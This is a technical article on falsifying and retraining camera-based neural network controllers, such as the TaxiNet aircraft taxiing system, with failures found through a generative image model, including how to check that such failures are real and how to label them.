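# Retraining camera-based controllers on failures found with a generative image model

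## The controller, the image generator and the retraining cycle

An image-based controller is a control system whose actions depend on a neural network that reads camera images. Such controllers can run cars, drones and robot arms, and engineers mostly check them by running many tests, on the road or in a simulator. Researchers can also train an image generator, a generative model that produces the image a camera might record in a given situation, use it in place of the camera, and search for generated images that make the vehicle fail. They can then add these failures to the training data and retrain the controller. This is meant to make the controller safer, but the controller may merely adapt to the generator's peculiarities, because a generator makes mistakes that no camera makes.

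### TaxiNet

Several studies in this field use the same example, TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed for a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network works. A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward along the runway. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A handwritten rule turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

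Much of the mathematical work uses a far smaller network for the same task, so its results may not hold for Boeing's network. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) built the smaller network in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, for a Cessna that taxis at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane. They shrank each colour image from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 grey pixels and trained a network with 32 hidden units to estimate position and heading from those 128 values. They also defined failure more loosely, as reaching 10 m from the centreline.

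Write $p$ for the cross-track error and $\psi$ for the heading error. In the version that most later studies use, the aircraft moves according to

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\psi_t, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi_t,$$

and the steering angle is

$$\phi_t = -0.74\,\hat p_t - 0.44\,\hat\psi_t .$$

Here $v$ is the speed (5 m/s), $L$ the distance between front and back wheels (5 m) and $\Delta t$ the time step (0.05 s). The hats mark the network's estimates. The steering angle changes only once a second.

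The network affects the motion only through $\hat p$ and $\hat\psi$, which it estimates anew from each image. If the aircraft's heading is off by 10 degrees, it drifts sideways by about 0.87 m every second, so from the centreline it breaks Boeing's limit in under two seconds unless the steering corrects it. The system is a closed loop, meaning that the controller's action changes the aircraft's state, which changes the next image. A single bad estimate may do little harm, since a good estimate from the next image steers the aircraft back, but errors that recur in the same direction add up. The network's average error on a set of photographs is therefore not enough to tell whether the aircraft stays on the runway.

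Fremont and colleagues tested whether the network or the steering rule caused TaxiNet's failures. They reran the failures they had found, giving the steering rule the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time. Retraining TaxiNet therefore means retraining the network that processes the images and leaving the steering rule unchanged.

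### A generator in place of the camera

Proving something about this loop, or searching it thoroughly, requires knowing which images the camera can deliver from a given position. The aircraft's motion and the neural network can both be written as formulas, but the camera cannot. The runway seen from 2 m left of the centreline looks different at noon and at dusk, under cloud, and with or without tyre marks. Fremont and colleagues found that the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture on clear afternoons, was enough to disrupt TaxiNet. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that nobody can write down the set of all images showing a car 5 m ahead, because the set depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. Geometric camera models exist, but they break down in complex scenes.

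One way around this is to start from recorded images and alter their pixels. Using changes of at most 0.028 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, Julian and colleagues found a sequence of 26 altered images that caused the aircraft to leave the taxiway. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) objected that such noise leaves out lighting and skid marks, the variations a camera would capture on a real runway, and proposed learning the variation from images instead.

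Three kinds of generative image model are common. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Engineers train the two against each other. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each training image into a short vector and rebuilds the image from it, and it can then produce new images from new vectors. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise until an image remains. Any of the three can simulate a camera if it also takes the vehicle's state as an input.

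Katz and colleagues chose a GAN. They collected 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. Their generator takes four numbers. Two are the state, $p$ and $\psi$. The other two form the latent code, the vector that sets whatever the state leaves open, which in this case is mainly how far along the runway the aircraft is and hence where the dashes of the centreline fall. The output is an image of 128 pixels, which goes straight into the controller. Generator and controller together make one network with four inputs instead of 128, and existing verification programs can handle four. (They could not handle the first generator, a convolutional network, so Katz and colleagues trained a plainer one to imitate it.)

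They then divided the state space into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle that any latent code could produce in each cell. They used these ranges to work out where the aircraft could go next. The analysis guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft is also guaranteed to reach a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and remain there. The analysis was inconclusive for starting points near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

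This guarantee is stronger than any number of test runs because it covers every image the generator can produce, but it covers only those images. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they measured the gap by computing how far each training image lay from the nearest generated one. One of the two generators they compared did badly because it produced only views from between the centreline dashes. They also noticed that latent codes near the edge of the permitted range often gave images with visible flaws, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. The "true" images in their study were X-Plane renderings, so even if the generator had matched them perfectly, the guarantee would have applied only to simulated images.

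Later work has modified this method. Cai and colleagues tightened the calculation, which shrank the computed region in which the aircraft ends up from 661 cells to 240, and applied the method to a car's emergency brake. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) moved from checking the controller to training it with the generator in the loop, training more often on starting states from which safety is hard to prove. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the GAN with a model whose latent codes represent physical quantities such as lighting. Their comparison suggests that the runway is an easy case. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the GAN of Katz and colleagues scored 0.855 on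 runway images it had not trained on, while the GAN for a greyscale driving scene scored 0.449.

### Two sets of failures

The notation of Ma and colleagues separates the real camera from its replacement. Let $s$ be the state of the system and $w$ the environment, meaning everything else that affects the picture. The real camera is an unknown function $h$ that delivers the image $h(s, w)$. The generator is a known function $g$ that delivers $g(s, z)$, where $z$ is the latent code. The controller $\pi_\theta$ turns an image into an action, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training changes. If $f$ describes the motion, one step of the loop is

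$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ \pi_\theta(h(s_t, w_t))\big) \quad\text{or}\quad s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ \pi_\theta(g(s_t, z_t))\big),$$

with the real camera on the left and the generator on the right. Each loop has its own set of failures over a horizon of $T$ steps:

$$F_h(\theta) = \{(s_0, w_0, \dots, w_{T-1}) : \text{the loop with } h \text{ breaks the requirement}\},$$
$$F_g(\theta) = \{(s_0, z_0, \dots, z_{T-1}) : \text{the loop with } g \text{ breaks the requirement}\}.$$

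Engineers call the search for a member of such a set falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines it as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes a system violate its specification. For image-based controllers, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) describes the target as the visual inputs that lead to safety violations in the closed loop. With a generator, the disturbances are latent codes, so a computer can run the loop on one sequence of codes after another and record each failure. This search explores $F_g$, but a passenger's safety depends on $F_h$, where nobody can choose $w$ at will.

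How much $F_g$ reveals about $F_h$ depends on how $g$ relates to $h$. Ma and colleagues assume that

$$\sup_{s,\,w}\ \inf_{z}\ \lVert h(s,w) - g(s,z)\rVert \le \epsilon ,$$

which means that every real image has a generated counterpart within a distance $\epsilon$. This is a demand for coverage. If it holds, and the verifier also checks every image within $\epsilon$ of a generated one, a proof of safety carries over to the real camera. The generator may produce any number of impossible images besides. They make the proof harder to obtain, but they cannot make it wrong.

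Unrealistic images are a bigger problem for retraining, which also needs validity, meaning that a high share of generated images, or of found failures, correspond to something a real camera could see in that state. The inequality places no limit on images that resemble nothing a camera would record, and nothing steers a search for failures away from them. An image in which a generator artifact bends the runway's centreline may well be the easiest way to make the aircraft leave the runway. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that latent codes make validity harder to achieve because researchers must allow codes with no physical meaning a wide range, which produces a far larger set of images than the camera's. In the surrogate system of Akinwande and colleagues, the latent code may change freely at every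 step, so the light can jump from one frame to the next even when each image is plausible on its own.

Let $R_h(\theta)$ and $R_g(\theta)$ be the probabilities that a run fails when the starting state and the environment (for $R_h$) or the latent codes (for $R_g$) come from a fixed distribution. Retraining replaces $\theta$ with $\theta'$, and it is a repair if $R_h(\theta') < R_h(\theta)$. If $R_g$ falls and $R_h$ does not, the retraining has only fitted the controller to the generator. Since $h$ has no formula, estimating $R_h$ requires real images or images rendered by a separate program.

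### The cycle

Each round of the retraining cycle begins with a search. Suppose it finds a latent code for which the aircraft is 3 m to the right of the centreline but the network estimates that it is 3 m to the left. The steering rule then turns the aircraft further to the right, and after a few more such images it leaves the runway.

The next step is to check whether each image shows a runway as the wing camera could have recorded it, or an artifact. Each image that passes needs a label, which is the output the network should have given. For TaxiNet, the label can be the true position that the generator received as an input, but it is only right if the generator drew the runway where that position puts it. A controller that goes directly from image to steering angle needs a correct steering angle instead, which has to come from another source. The engineers then mix the labelled failures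 with the ordinary training data and train the network on the mixture.

The next step is to test the retrained controller outside the generator, on real or independently rendered images. These should preferably show held-out conditions, meaning a place, time, weather or set of objects that was not in the training data of either the controller or the generator. The search then starts again, because $F_g(\theta')$ is a different set from $F_g(\theta)$, and old failures may have disappeared while new ones appeared. Fremont and colleagues completed one full round with TaxiNet, although they searched simulator settings such as time of day and cloud rather than latent codes. The retrained network kept to the centreline more often.

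The value of such a cycle depends on whether retraining repairs the controller or just fits it to the generator. It also depends on how well the retrained controller performs under held-out conditions, such as at another airport or in weather the generator never produced. Finally, it depends on whether the search eventually finds no more failures or each round of training leaves new ones for the next search to find.

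## Checking that a found failure is real before training on it

Some of the failures a search finds would never occur with real camera images, so engineers need to separate them from the real ones before training. Most measurements of how many generated failures are false come from image classifiers, which name the object in a single picture, so the results apply only partly to vehicles.

### How a generated failure can be false

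The most obvious kind of false failure comes from an image that doesn't look like anything a camera would record, such as a runway whose centreline forks or whose edge fades into grey. Katz and colleagues noticed flawed images of this kind near the limits of their latent codes.

A plausible image can also show the wrong state. Suppose the generator receives a position 3 m to the right of the centreline but draws the runway as it looks from 1 m to the right. TaxiNet estimates 1 m, which is correct for the image. If the generator makes the same 2 m error at every step, the steering rule stops correcting when the aircraft is 2 m off the centreline, beyond Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. The search then records a failure, even though TaxiNet's estimate was correct for every image. The mistake can only be found by comparing each image with the state it was meant to show.

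Finally, a failure may depend on a sequence of images that no camera could produce, even if each image is right for its state. The latent code used by Katz and colleagues mainly sets the aircraft's position along the runway. At 5 m/s the aircraft covers 5 m between steering decisions, but a search that can choose a new code each time can move the view from one end of the 200-metre stretch to the other and back. If the network misjudges the position at one spot, the search can show it that spot at every step, whereas a real aircraft passes it once.

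When Ma and colleagues compute which states the vehicle can reach at the next step, they also allow every latent code, whatever the previous one was, so the code can jump between steps. This only makes a proof of safety more cautious, because a controller that stays safe when the code jumps also stays safe when it is steady. But a failure that depends on the jumps is not evidence that the real vehicle would fail.

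### Validity and coverage

The coverage condition behind Ma and colleagues' guarantee, their Assumption 1, starts from any real image and asks for a generated one within $\epsilon$. The corresponding condition for validity starts from any generated image and asks for a real one nearby, in the same state:

$$\sup_{s,z}\ \inf_{w}\ \lVert g(s,z) - h(s,w)\rVert \le \epsilon'.$$

Hardly any generator meets the validity condition for every code, so studies usually measure the share of images that pass.

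Neither condition implies the other. A generator that ignores its latent code and returns one genuine photograph for each state has perfect validity but almost no coverage. A generator that copies a latent code of 128 numbers into the 128 pixels of its image can produce every image of that size, so it meets Assumption 1 with $\epsilon = 0$. But nearly all its images are noise, and a search through its codes would return noise that makes the controller steer the aircraft off the runway. Failures found with a generator that meets Assumption 1 may therefore have no real counterpart.

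The same one-sidedness appears in the theorem that Ma and colleagues derive from the assumption:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_K(s_0, \pi) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}_K(s_0, \pi, g).$$

The left-hand set contains the states that the vehicle can reach from $s_0$ within $K$ steps when the controller sees real images. The right-hand set contains those it can reach when the controller may see any image within $\epsilon$ of a generated one. If the right-hand set contains no unsafe state, neither does the left-hand set. If the right-hand set does contain one, the vehicle might not be able to reach that state in reality.

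They call their guarantee semi-probabilistic because it holds for every latent code but only for a proportion of starting states. They draw $N$ starting states at random and count the number $|V|$ from which they can prove safety. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr[\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}] \ \ge\ \frac{|V|}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} .$$

With their sample of 2,000 states, the deduction at 95% confidence is about 3 percentage points. This accounts for chance in the sampling of starting states, but not for a generator that misses part of reality. Ma and colleagues report no measured value of $\epsilon$ for any of their generators. They say that in practice the assumption amounts to having enough training data and a rich enough generator.

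Their training method also works against the generator. They first train a controller to imitate a conventional, hand-tuned one, and keep a copy as an anchor. They then minimise

$$\mathcal L = \lambda_1 \mathcal L_{acc} + \lambda_2 \mathcal L_{safety}, \qquad \mathcal L_{safety} = \frac{|\overline\sigma_K| + |\underline\sigma_K|}{K-1}.$$

The term $\mathcal L_{acc}$ penalises departures from the anchor's actions. The values $\overline\sigma_K$ and $\underline\sigma_K$ are upper and lower bounds, computed by a verification program, on how far the vehicle can stray from the centre of its lane. The horizon $K$ grows in stages during training. Because the bounds cover every latent code, a single code that yields a flawed image can determine them, and training then adjusts the controller to that image. A starting state may also enter the store of difficult cases because the generator draws it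 badly, and the procedure does not distinguish such a state from one that is hard to drive from.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on aircraft taxiing in X-Plane, lane following in the driving simulator CARLA, and lane following with a one-tenth-scale car in a physical model city. They trained a generator for each simulator on 20,000 images, then adapted the CARLA generator to the model city using only 400 hand-annotated photographs, which is weak grounds for assuming that it covers what the car's camera would see. All images were greyscale and 8 by 16 pixels. In each setting, the method gave higher proven lower bounds on safety than three existing ways of training safe controllers, with driving scores about as good. The bounds apply to the generator's images. The driving scores came from 100 random starts of 200 steps, but Ma and colleagues do not specify whether those runs used images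 from the generator or from the simulator or camera. The results therefore show that the method makes controllers easier to prove safe with respect to a generator, but not how many of the failures it trained away were real.

### Why false failures pile up

A small share of flawed images from the generator can cause most of the failures found, because the search keeps only images that make the controller fail. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 2% of generated images are flawed, and that the controller fails on half of those but on only 1% of sound images. Out of 10,000 images, the 200 flawed ones cause 100 failures and the 9,800 sound ones cause 98. Just over half of the 198 failures then come from flawed images.

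In general, if a share $a$ of images is flawed, and flawed and sound images cause failure at rates $q$ and $r$, the share of artifacts among the failures is

$$\frac{aq}{aq + (1-a)\,r}.$$

As the controller improves, $r$ shrinks and this share grows. If the controller in the example improves until only 0.1% of sound images defeat it, while flawed images still defeat it half the time, artifacts make up 91% of the list. Similarly, Riccio and Tonella (2022) mention in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that, in their earlier experiment, failures generated for a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one. Engineers who repeat the retraining cycle should therefore expect to check failures more carefully in later rounds.

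The problem is worse when a failure takes several bad images in a row. If it takes five, and the search draws each independently from the list above, only about 3% of such sequences contain no artifact.

The example also assumes that images come at random, whereas a search moves towards regions where failures are common, and flawed images may be common there too. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) tests a traffic sign classifier on images from a VAE trained on German signs, and finds that the failure rate depends strongly on the region. No image from the centre of the latent space caused a failure. The failure rate was about 8% for codes sampled at random within one standard deviation of the centre, and 33% within two. A search that could shift each code by up to half a standard deviation raised the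 8% to 76%. Speth and colleagues warn that codes far from the centre can produce unrealistic images, but they do not count how many of their failures were realistic. The rise from 0 to 33% could therefore reflect signs that are hard to classify, unrealistic images or both.

They do have evidence that the search finds some real weaknesses. They deliberately mislabelled training images that had bright surroundings, trained a classifier on them, and searched for its failures. For one type of sign, about 1,200 of 2,000 test images from the search had bright surroundings, compared with about 1,000 of 2,000 from random sampling. Planting a known fault is a useful test of the whole procedure, though here the search did only somewhat better than random sampling.

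### How many failures survive human inspection

In the main study of this question, Riccio and Tonella ran five programs that generate test images for classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects, and kept only the images that the classifier got wrong. Two of the programs, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, work inside a generative model. The other three alter pixels or a drawing of the digit. The study used 220 human judges, with two judging each image. They could name what the image showed or answer that it showed nothing of the required kind.

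People accepted 96% of the generated digits and 81% of the house numbers as valid, averaged over the programs. Only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the intended digit. Sinvad changes latent codes without keeping them within the range seen in training. People accepted 90% of its house numbers but found the intended digit in only 9% of those, so the classifier had not necessarily made a mistake on the other 91%.

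This problem in testing a classifier is like drawing a runway from the wrong position when testing a controller. It happens because a search that rewards an answer of "7" instead of "1" can succeed by finding a 1 that the classifier misreads or by gradually turning the 1 into a 7.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, using the same search program for all three. The program starts from a latent code whose image the classifier labels correctly, makes 25 random variations, keeps those that bring the classifier closest to an error, and recombines them for up to 250 rounds. The table shows the results for the larger of the study's two step sizes. Each entry gives the number of failures found, how many of them two assessors agreed were valid, and how many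 of those still showed the intended class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

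In total, the searches found 1,104 failures, of which 687 were valid and 363, about a third, were genuine mistakes by the classifier. The share of genuine mistakes varied widely, from 5 of 69 failures with the GAN on small colour photographs to 63 of 73 with the diffusion model on pizzas. Newer types of generator are not always better, since the diffusion model did worst on digits and house numbers. An engineer therefore cannot apply a validity figure from one generator and task to another.

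Engineers can also reduce the number of artifacts before the search begins. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pulled each latent code $w$ towards the average code $\bar w$,

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1,$$

where a smaller $\psi$ gives more typical images. They collected 25 failures per setting after an automatic filter, and two assessors decided whether each was a valid example of its class. On handwritten digits, lowering $\psi$ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of valid failures from 11 to 20. On small colour photographs it rose from 13 to 17, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few images. The valid images also became more alike, with a standard measure of perceptual difference falling from 0.194 to 0.152 for digits and from 0.424 to 0.383 for photographs. So the gain in validity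 came at some cost in variety, and on digits pushing $\psi$ further to 0.5 lowered the valid count again, to 17. Katz and colleagues made a similar trade when they cut their codes to ±0.8, and by their measure it cost them little coverage.

All three studies judged single images with a class label. None tested whether a sequence of images could occur, and their standard of validity is too loose for a vehicle. Riccio and Tonella count an image as valid if a person can confidently name what it shows, even if it looks unrealistic. By that standard, any picture recognisable as a runway would count as valid, wherever the centreline was.

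### Checks before training

The easiest checks rerun the failure without anyone having to look at an image. Engineers can test whether perception is at fault by replacing the network's estimate with the true state and running the loop again, as Fremont and colleagues did with Boeing's TaxiNet. If the vehicle still fails, better perception would not have prevented the failure. In the smaller taxiing system, for example, an aircraft that starts 9.5 m from the centreline and points 20 degrees outwards crosses the 10 m line in about a third of a second, before the steering rule can turn it round, however accurate the estimates are. Such a case should not go into the network's training data as a perception error.

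Rerunning the failure with the true state in place of the controller's estimate takes very little compute, but it doesn't show whether the controller misread a realistic image or the failure came from an artifact in a generated one. Both kinds of failure disappear when the controller no longer relies on images. The rerun also requires a controller that estimates the state as a separate step. The controllers of Ma and colleagues go straight from image to action, so the conventional controller they imitated could take over for the rerun.

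In a second rerun, engineers hold the latent code fixed for the whole run or limit how much it may change per step. If the vehicle no longer fails, the failure depended on jumps in the code. The limit is hard to choose because some parts of the image should change faster than others. Lighting hardly changes in ten seconds, but the dashes of the centreline go past continually. In the taxiing generator, the same two numbers control the dashes and everything else in the image that the state doesn't determine, so a fixed code would freeze the aircraft's view at one spot on the runway. A small change in the code also doesn't guarantee a small change in the image. Riccio and Tonella identify this lack of continuity in latent space as the root cause of invalid images from generative models.

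Failures that recur in the reruns still need a check on the images themselves. The most direct check is to place the vehicle in the same state in a simulator and render what the camera would see. This guards against generated images that show the wrong state as well as ones that look unrealistic, because the simulator draws the runway from the requested position. The simulator needs a model of the place. X-Plane has one for a runway, but somebody would have to build one for most streets. Latent codes also have no units, so engineers cannot look up which time of day or cloud cover a code stands for. They have to render the state under many settings to see whether any reproduces the failure. If none does, the cause may be an artifact in the generated image or a real condition that the simulator cannot render.

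Katz and colleagues compared their system's behavior as a whole on X-Plane images and on generated ones. The network's estimates scattered similarly around the true values on both, and the aircraft followed similar paths from nine starting positions. This is good evidence about typical images but weaker evidence about failures, because a search for failures favors unusual images. Since the generator was trained on X-Plane images, the comparison can reveal errors the generator introduced, but not differences between X-Plane and a real runway.

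Without a simulator, engineers can look for the recorded image nearest to the generated one, preferably among images taken in nearly the same state. This reverses the coverage measurement of Katz and colleagues. The search takes little computation, but pixel distance is a poor guide to what matters for steering. On Katz and colleagues' scale, turning one pixel from white to black is a distance of 1. The altered images with which Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer drove the aircraft off the taxiway differed from the originals by at most 0.028 per pixel, or a distance of at most 0.32 over 128 pixels. An image can therefore be very close to a real one and still cause a failure that the real one would not. A real image of the first snow of the year, on the other hand, is far from everything recorded in summer, so a strict threshold discards some of the most useful failures.

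Engineers can use a second generator, with a different design or different random starting values, to check whether a failure comes from a flaw peculiar to the first. They give it the same state and search its codes for an image that causes the same failure. The time needed to train a generator depends on the images. Maryam and colleagues needed seven and a half hours to train a GAN on small colour photographs and list 15 days for the one they used on ImageNet. If both generators learned from the same recordings, they share whatever is missing or mislabelled there, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the failure is real. A failure that the second generator doesn't reproduce may still be real, because that generator may be unable to produce the necessary image. For example, one of Katz and colleagues' generators produced only views from between the centreline dashes, so it could not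 have confirmed a failure that involved a dash.

Automatic validity detectors are meant to sort valid images from invalid ones without people. They usually use a VAE trained on the same images as the controller. The VAE compresses and rebuilds each generated image, and the detector rejects those the VAE rebuilds badly. Riccio and Tonella tested two of these detectors, DAIV and SelfOracle, the latter developed for self-driving systems. The detectors passed 84% of all images and agreed with people in 78% of cases. But most of the images were valid, so a detector that passed every image would also have scored well. According to the published counts, people rejected 26 images from the two programs that work inside a generative model, and neither detector rejected any of them.

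The detectors can miss invalid images because they learn the same thing as the generator. A VAE trained on a varied collection of photographs can rebuild almost any mixture of familiar textures, even one that people see as an incoherent patchwork. Both detectors accepted every generated ImageNet picture, although people rejected some. They also rejected valid images. One program drew house numbers in plain black and white, and the detectors rejected almost all of them, although people recognised 61% as house numbers. Even a good detector of this kind would miss a runway drawn from the wrong position, because the image looks normal.

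*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) proposes a compromise called HiL-TV, which uses active learning: the program chooses which images people label and learns from their answers. The study compared it with two other detectors at several levels of labelling effort, using images derived from CIFAR-10 and an industrial dataset that two independent people had labelled. Learning from people's labels at least bases the detector's judgments on what people consider valid, rather than only on how closely an image resembles the training images.

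Researchers still measure other validity checks against human judgment, which is slow to collect. Maryam and colleagues needed 182 surveys and 364 participants. People also disagree with each other. On the generated house numbers, Riccio and Tonella's pairs of assessors gave the same verdict on only 68 to 76% of images, depending on the program. *DiffGAN* (2024), a study of images on which two networks give different answers, reduced the work by having experts judge a sample, then resampling their verdicts to estimate the valid share of the whole collection, with a confidence interval. If 30 of 100 sampled failures are invalid, the true invalid share is probably between about 21 and 39%. That estimate is enough to decide whether a generator is worth using, but it does not identify which of the unjudged failures are invalid.

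People can see that a centreline forks, but they cannot tell from the controller's image of 8 by 16 grey pixels whether the aircraft is 2 m or 3 m from the centreline. Detecting a wrong state requires a measurement, such as comparing the image with the simulator's rendering or using the recorded position of a matching photograph.

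## Labelling the failures, mixing them in and training

Failures that pass these checks need labels before they can enter the training data. Engineers also have to decide how heavily to weight the new images, and whether to continue training the old network or start again from scratch. Agarwal and Chinchali give the most direct published example of the procedure in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (2022). They searched a generator's latent codes for images that worsened the controller's performance, retrained the networks that process the images, and tested the retrained networks on images that the generator had not produced.

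### Searching for costly images

Agarwal and Chinchali's controller has three parts. A perception network compresses the camera image into a short vector. A planning network combines this vector with the vehicle's recent waypoints and predicts the next waypoints, the positions the vehicle should pass through. A model predictive controller (MPC) then uses a formula for the vehicle's motion to calculate the optimal way to follow them. Agarwal and Chinchali retrained the perception and planning networks and left the MPC fixed, much as Fremont and colleagues left TaxiNet's steering rule unchanged.

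Write $\hat y_t$ for the predicted waypoints, $s_t$ for the states that the MPC plans and $u_t$ for its steering and acceleration commands. The control cost of following $F$ waypoints is

$$J = \min_{s,\,u}\ \sum_{t=0}^{F} (\hat y_t - s_t)^\top Q\,(\hat y_t - s_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{F-1} u_t^\top R\, u_t .$$

The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties for missing a waypoint and for steering or accelerating hard, respectively. The minimum is over all plans that satisfy the vehicle's dynamics and limits.

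The image generator is the decoder half of a VAE. Unlike the taxiing generator of Katz and colleagues, it has no separate input for the state, so its latent code $z$ determines the whole image $x = g(z)$, including where the runway or the obstacles are. Every step from $z$ to $J$ is differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change in the code affects the cost:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat y}\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}.$$

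An ordinary attack on a perception network looks for any image the network gets wrong. Here the factor $\partial J/\partial \hat y$ is close to zero for errors that hardly affect the driving cost $J$, so those errors have little influence on the search.

The search changes the code by multiplying it by a matrix $A$, which Agarwal and Chinchali call the adversary, and adjusts $A$ to minimise

$$\mathcal L(A) = -J(\bar z) + \kappa\,\lVert z - \bar z\rVert^2, \qquad \bar z = Az .$$

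The weight $\kappa$ penalizes distance from the original image in latent space. A squared distance of 1 adds $\kappa$ to the loss, so moving that far lowers the loss only if the control cost $J$ rises by more than $\kappa$. Lowering $\kappa$ lets the new image move further from the original, which permits harder but possibly less realistic images. The experiments used 30 for the simplest task and 100 for the other two. In a test of values from 0.3 to 300 on 500 scenes, the control cost of the generated scenes fell as $\kappa$ rose. This confirms the effect on difficulty, but the test didn't measure whether the images became more realistic.

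The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw an image from the training set, together with its latent code, recent waypoints and label.
2. Create a new matrix $A$ with random entries.
3. Apply $A$ to the current code, generate the image, and run the old networks and the MPC on it to obtain $J$ and $\mathcal L$.
4. Adjust $A$ by one gradient step, and store the image if its $J$ is at least as high as that of any earlier image in this search.
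5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 between 5 and 15 times, depending on the task, then add the stored image and its label to the new dataset.
6. After enough images, retrain both networks on the old and new data together.

Each search is independent of the others, so they can all run in parallel.

The distance penalty is the algorithm's only protection against artifacts, and it discourages images far from the original without excluding them. In one scene with a robot arm, the search raised the control cost from 112 to 5,568. At $\kappa = 100$, a rise of that size outweighs the penalty for a squared distance of up to about 55. The search can therefore select an artifact if it raises the control cost enough. Step 4 weakens the protection further because it picks the image with the highest control cost, even if an image with a slightly lower cost is much closer to the original. Engineers who use the method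 would benefit from adding the validity checks before step 6.

The algorithm also has no threshold for failure. For each starting image, it keeps the image it finds with the highest $J$, whether or not the vehicle would have crashed or left the runway. As written, $J$ compares the planned path with the predicted waypoints, not the correct ones. A wrong waypoint that is easy to reach therefore gives a low $J$, so the search may miss errors that lead the vehicle gently in the wrong direction.

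### Choosing the label

Agarwal and Chinchali used two rules for labels. For taxiing, they kept the old label if the search had changed only the appearance of the scene, for example by blurring the centreline as fog would, because the aircraft was still in the same place. In their obstacle tasks, the search moved obstacles into the robot's way, so the old waypoints could lead into one. They labelled those scenes with new waypoints from a Frenet planner, a conventional program that plans a path relative to a reference line, which they gave full knowledge of the obstacles.

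Keeping the old label is safe only if the search hasn't moved the runway in the image. The taxiing VAE encodes lighting, position and heading together in 500 numbers, with no part of the code reserved for lighting. Agarwal and Chinchali argue that the distance penalty keeps the changes slight, but one of their examples turns an afternoon scene into a night scene in which only the centreline is faintly visible. A change that large could easily shift the line as well. The planner's labels can also be wrong. The planner needs the positions of the obstacles in the generated image, which a VAE does not output, and any mistake in recovering them carries over into the path.

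If the label is the state that the program requested from the generator, it inherits the generator's errors. Suppose the generator draws the view from 1 m whenever the program requests 3 m. If the training data contain 900 real images from 1 m and 100 of these generated ones, all looking alike, a network that minimises squared error will settle on

$$\hat p = \frac{900 \cdot 1 + 100 \cdot 3}{1000} = 1.2\ \text{m}.$$

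Training builds a consistent error like this one into the controller, whereas errors scattered evenly around the true position would largely cancel. If the same 0.2 m bias appeared in all views near the centreline, the aircraft would settle 0.2 m to one side of it.

A label can also be correct but useless. If the search darkens an image until the centreline disappears, the engineers still know the aircraft's position, but the network cannot recover it from the image. Training on squared error then pushes the estimate towards the average position over all such images. If the aircraft is left of the centreline as often as right, that average is zero, so the network would learn to estimate that the aircraft is on the centreline whenever the image is too dark, and the steering rule would stop correcting. Engineers should leave such images out, or use them to train a separate warning that the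 camera image is unusable.

### Why a failed run needs corrected actions

A failed run is a sequence of images and the actions that led to the failure. Training a controller to imitate those actions would teach it to fail, so each image needs to be labelled instead with the action that would have brought the vehicle back from the state it shows.

The correct position is a sufficient label for TaxiNet, because the steering rule turns it into the right action. If a controller maps images directly to actions, a person or another source must supply the correct action.

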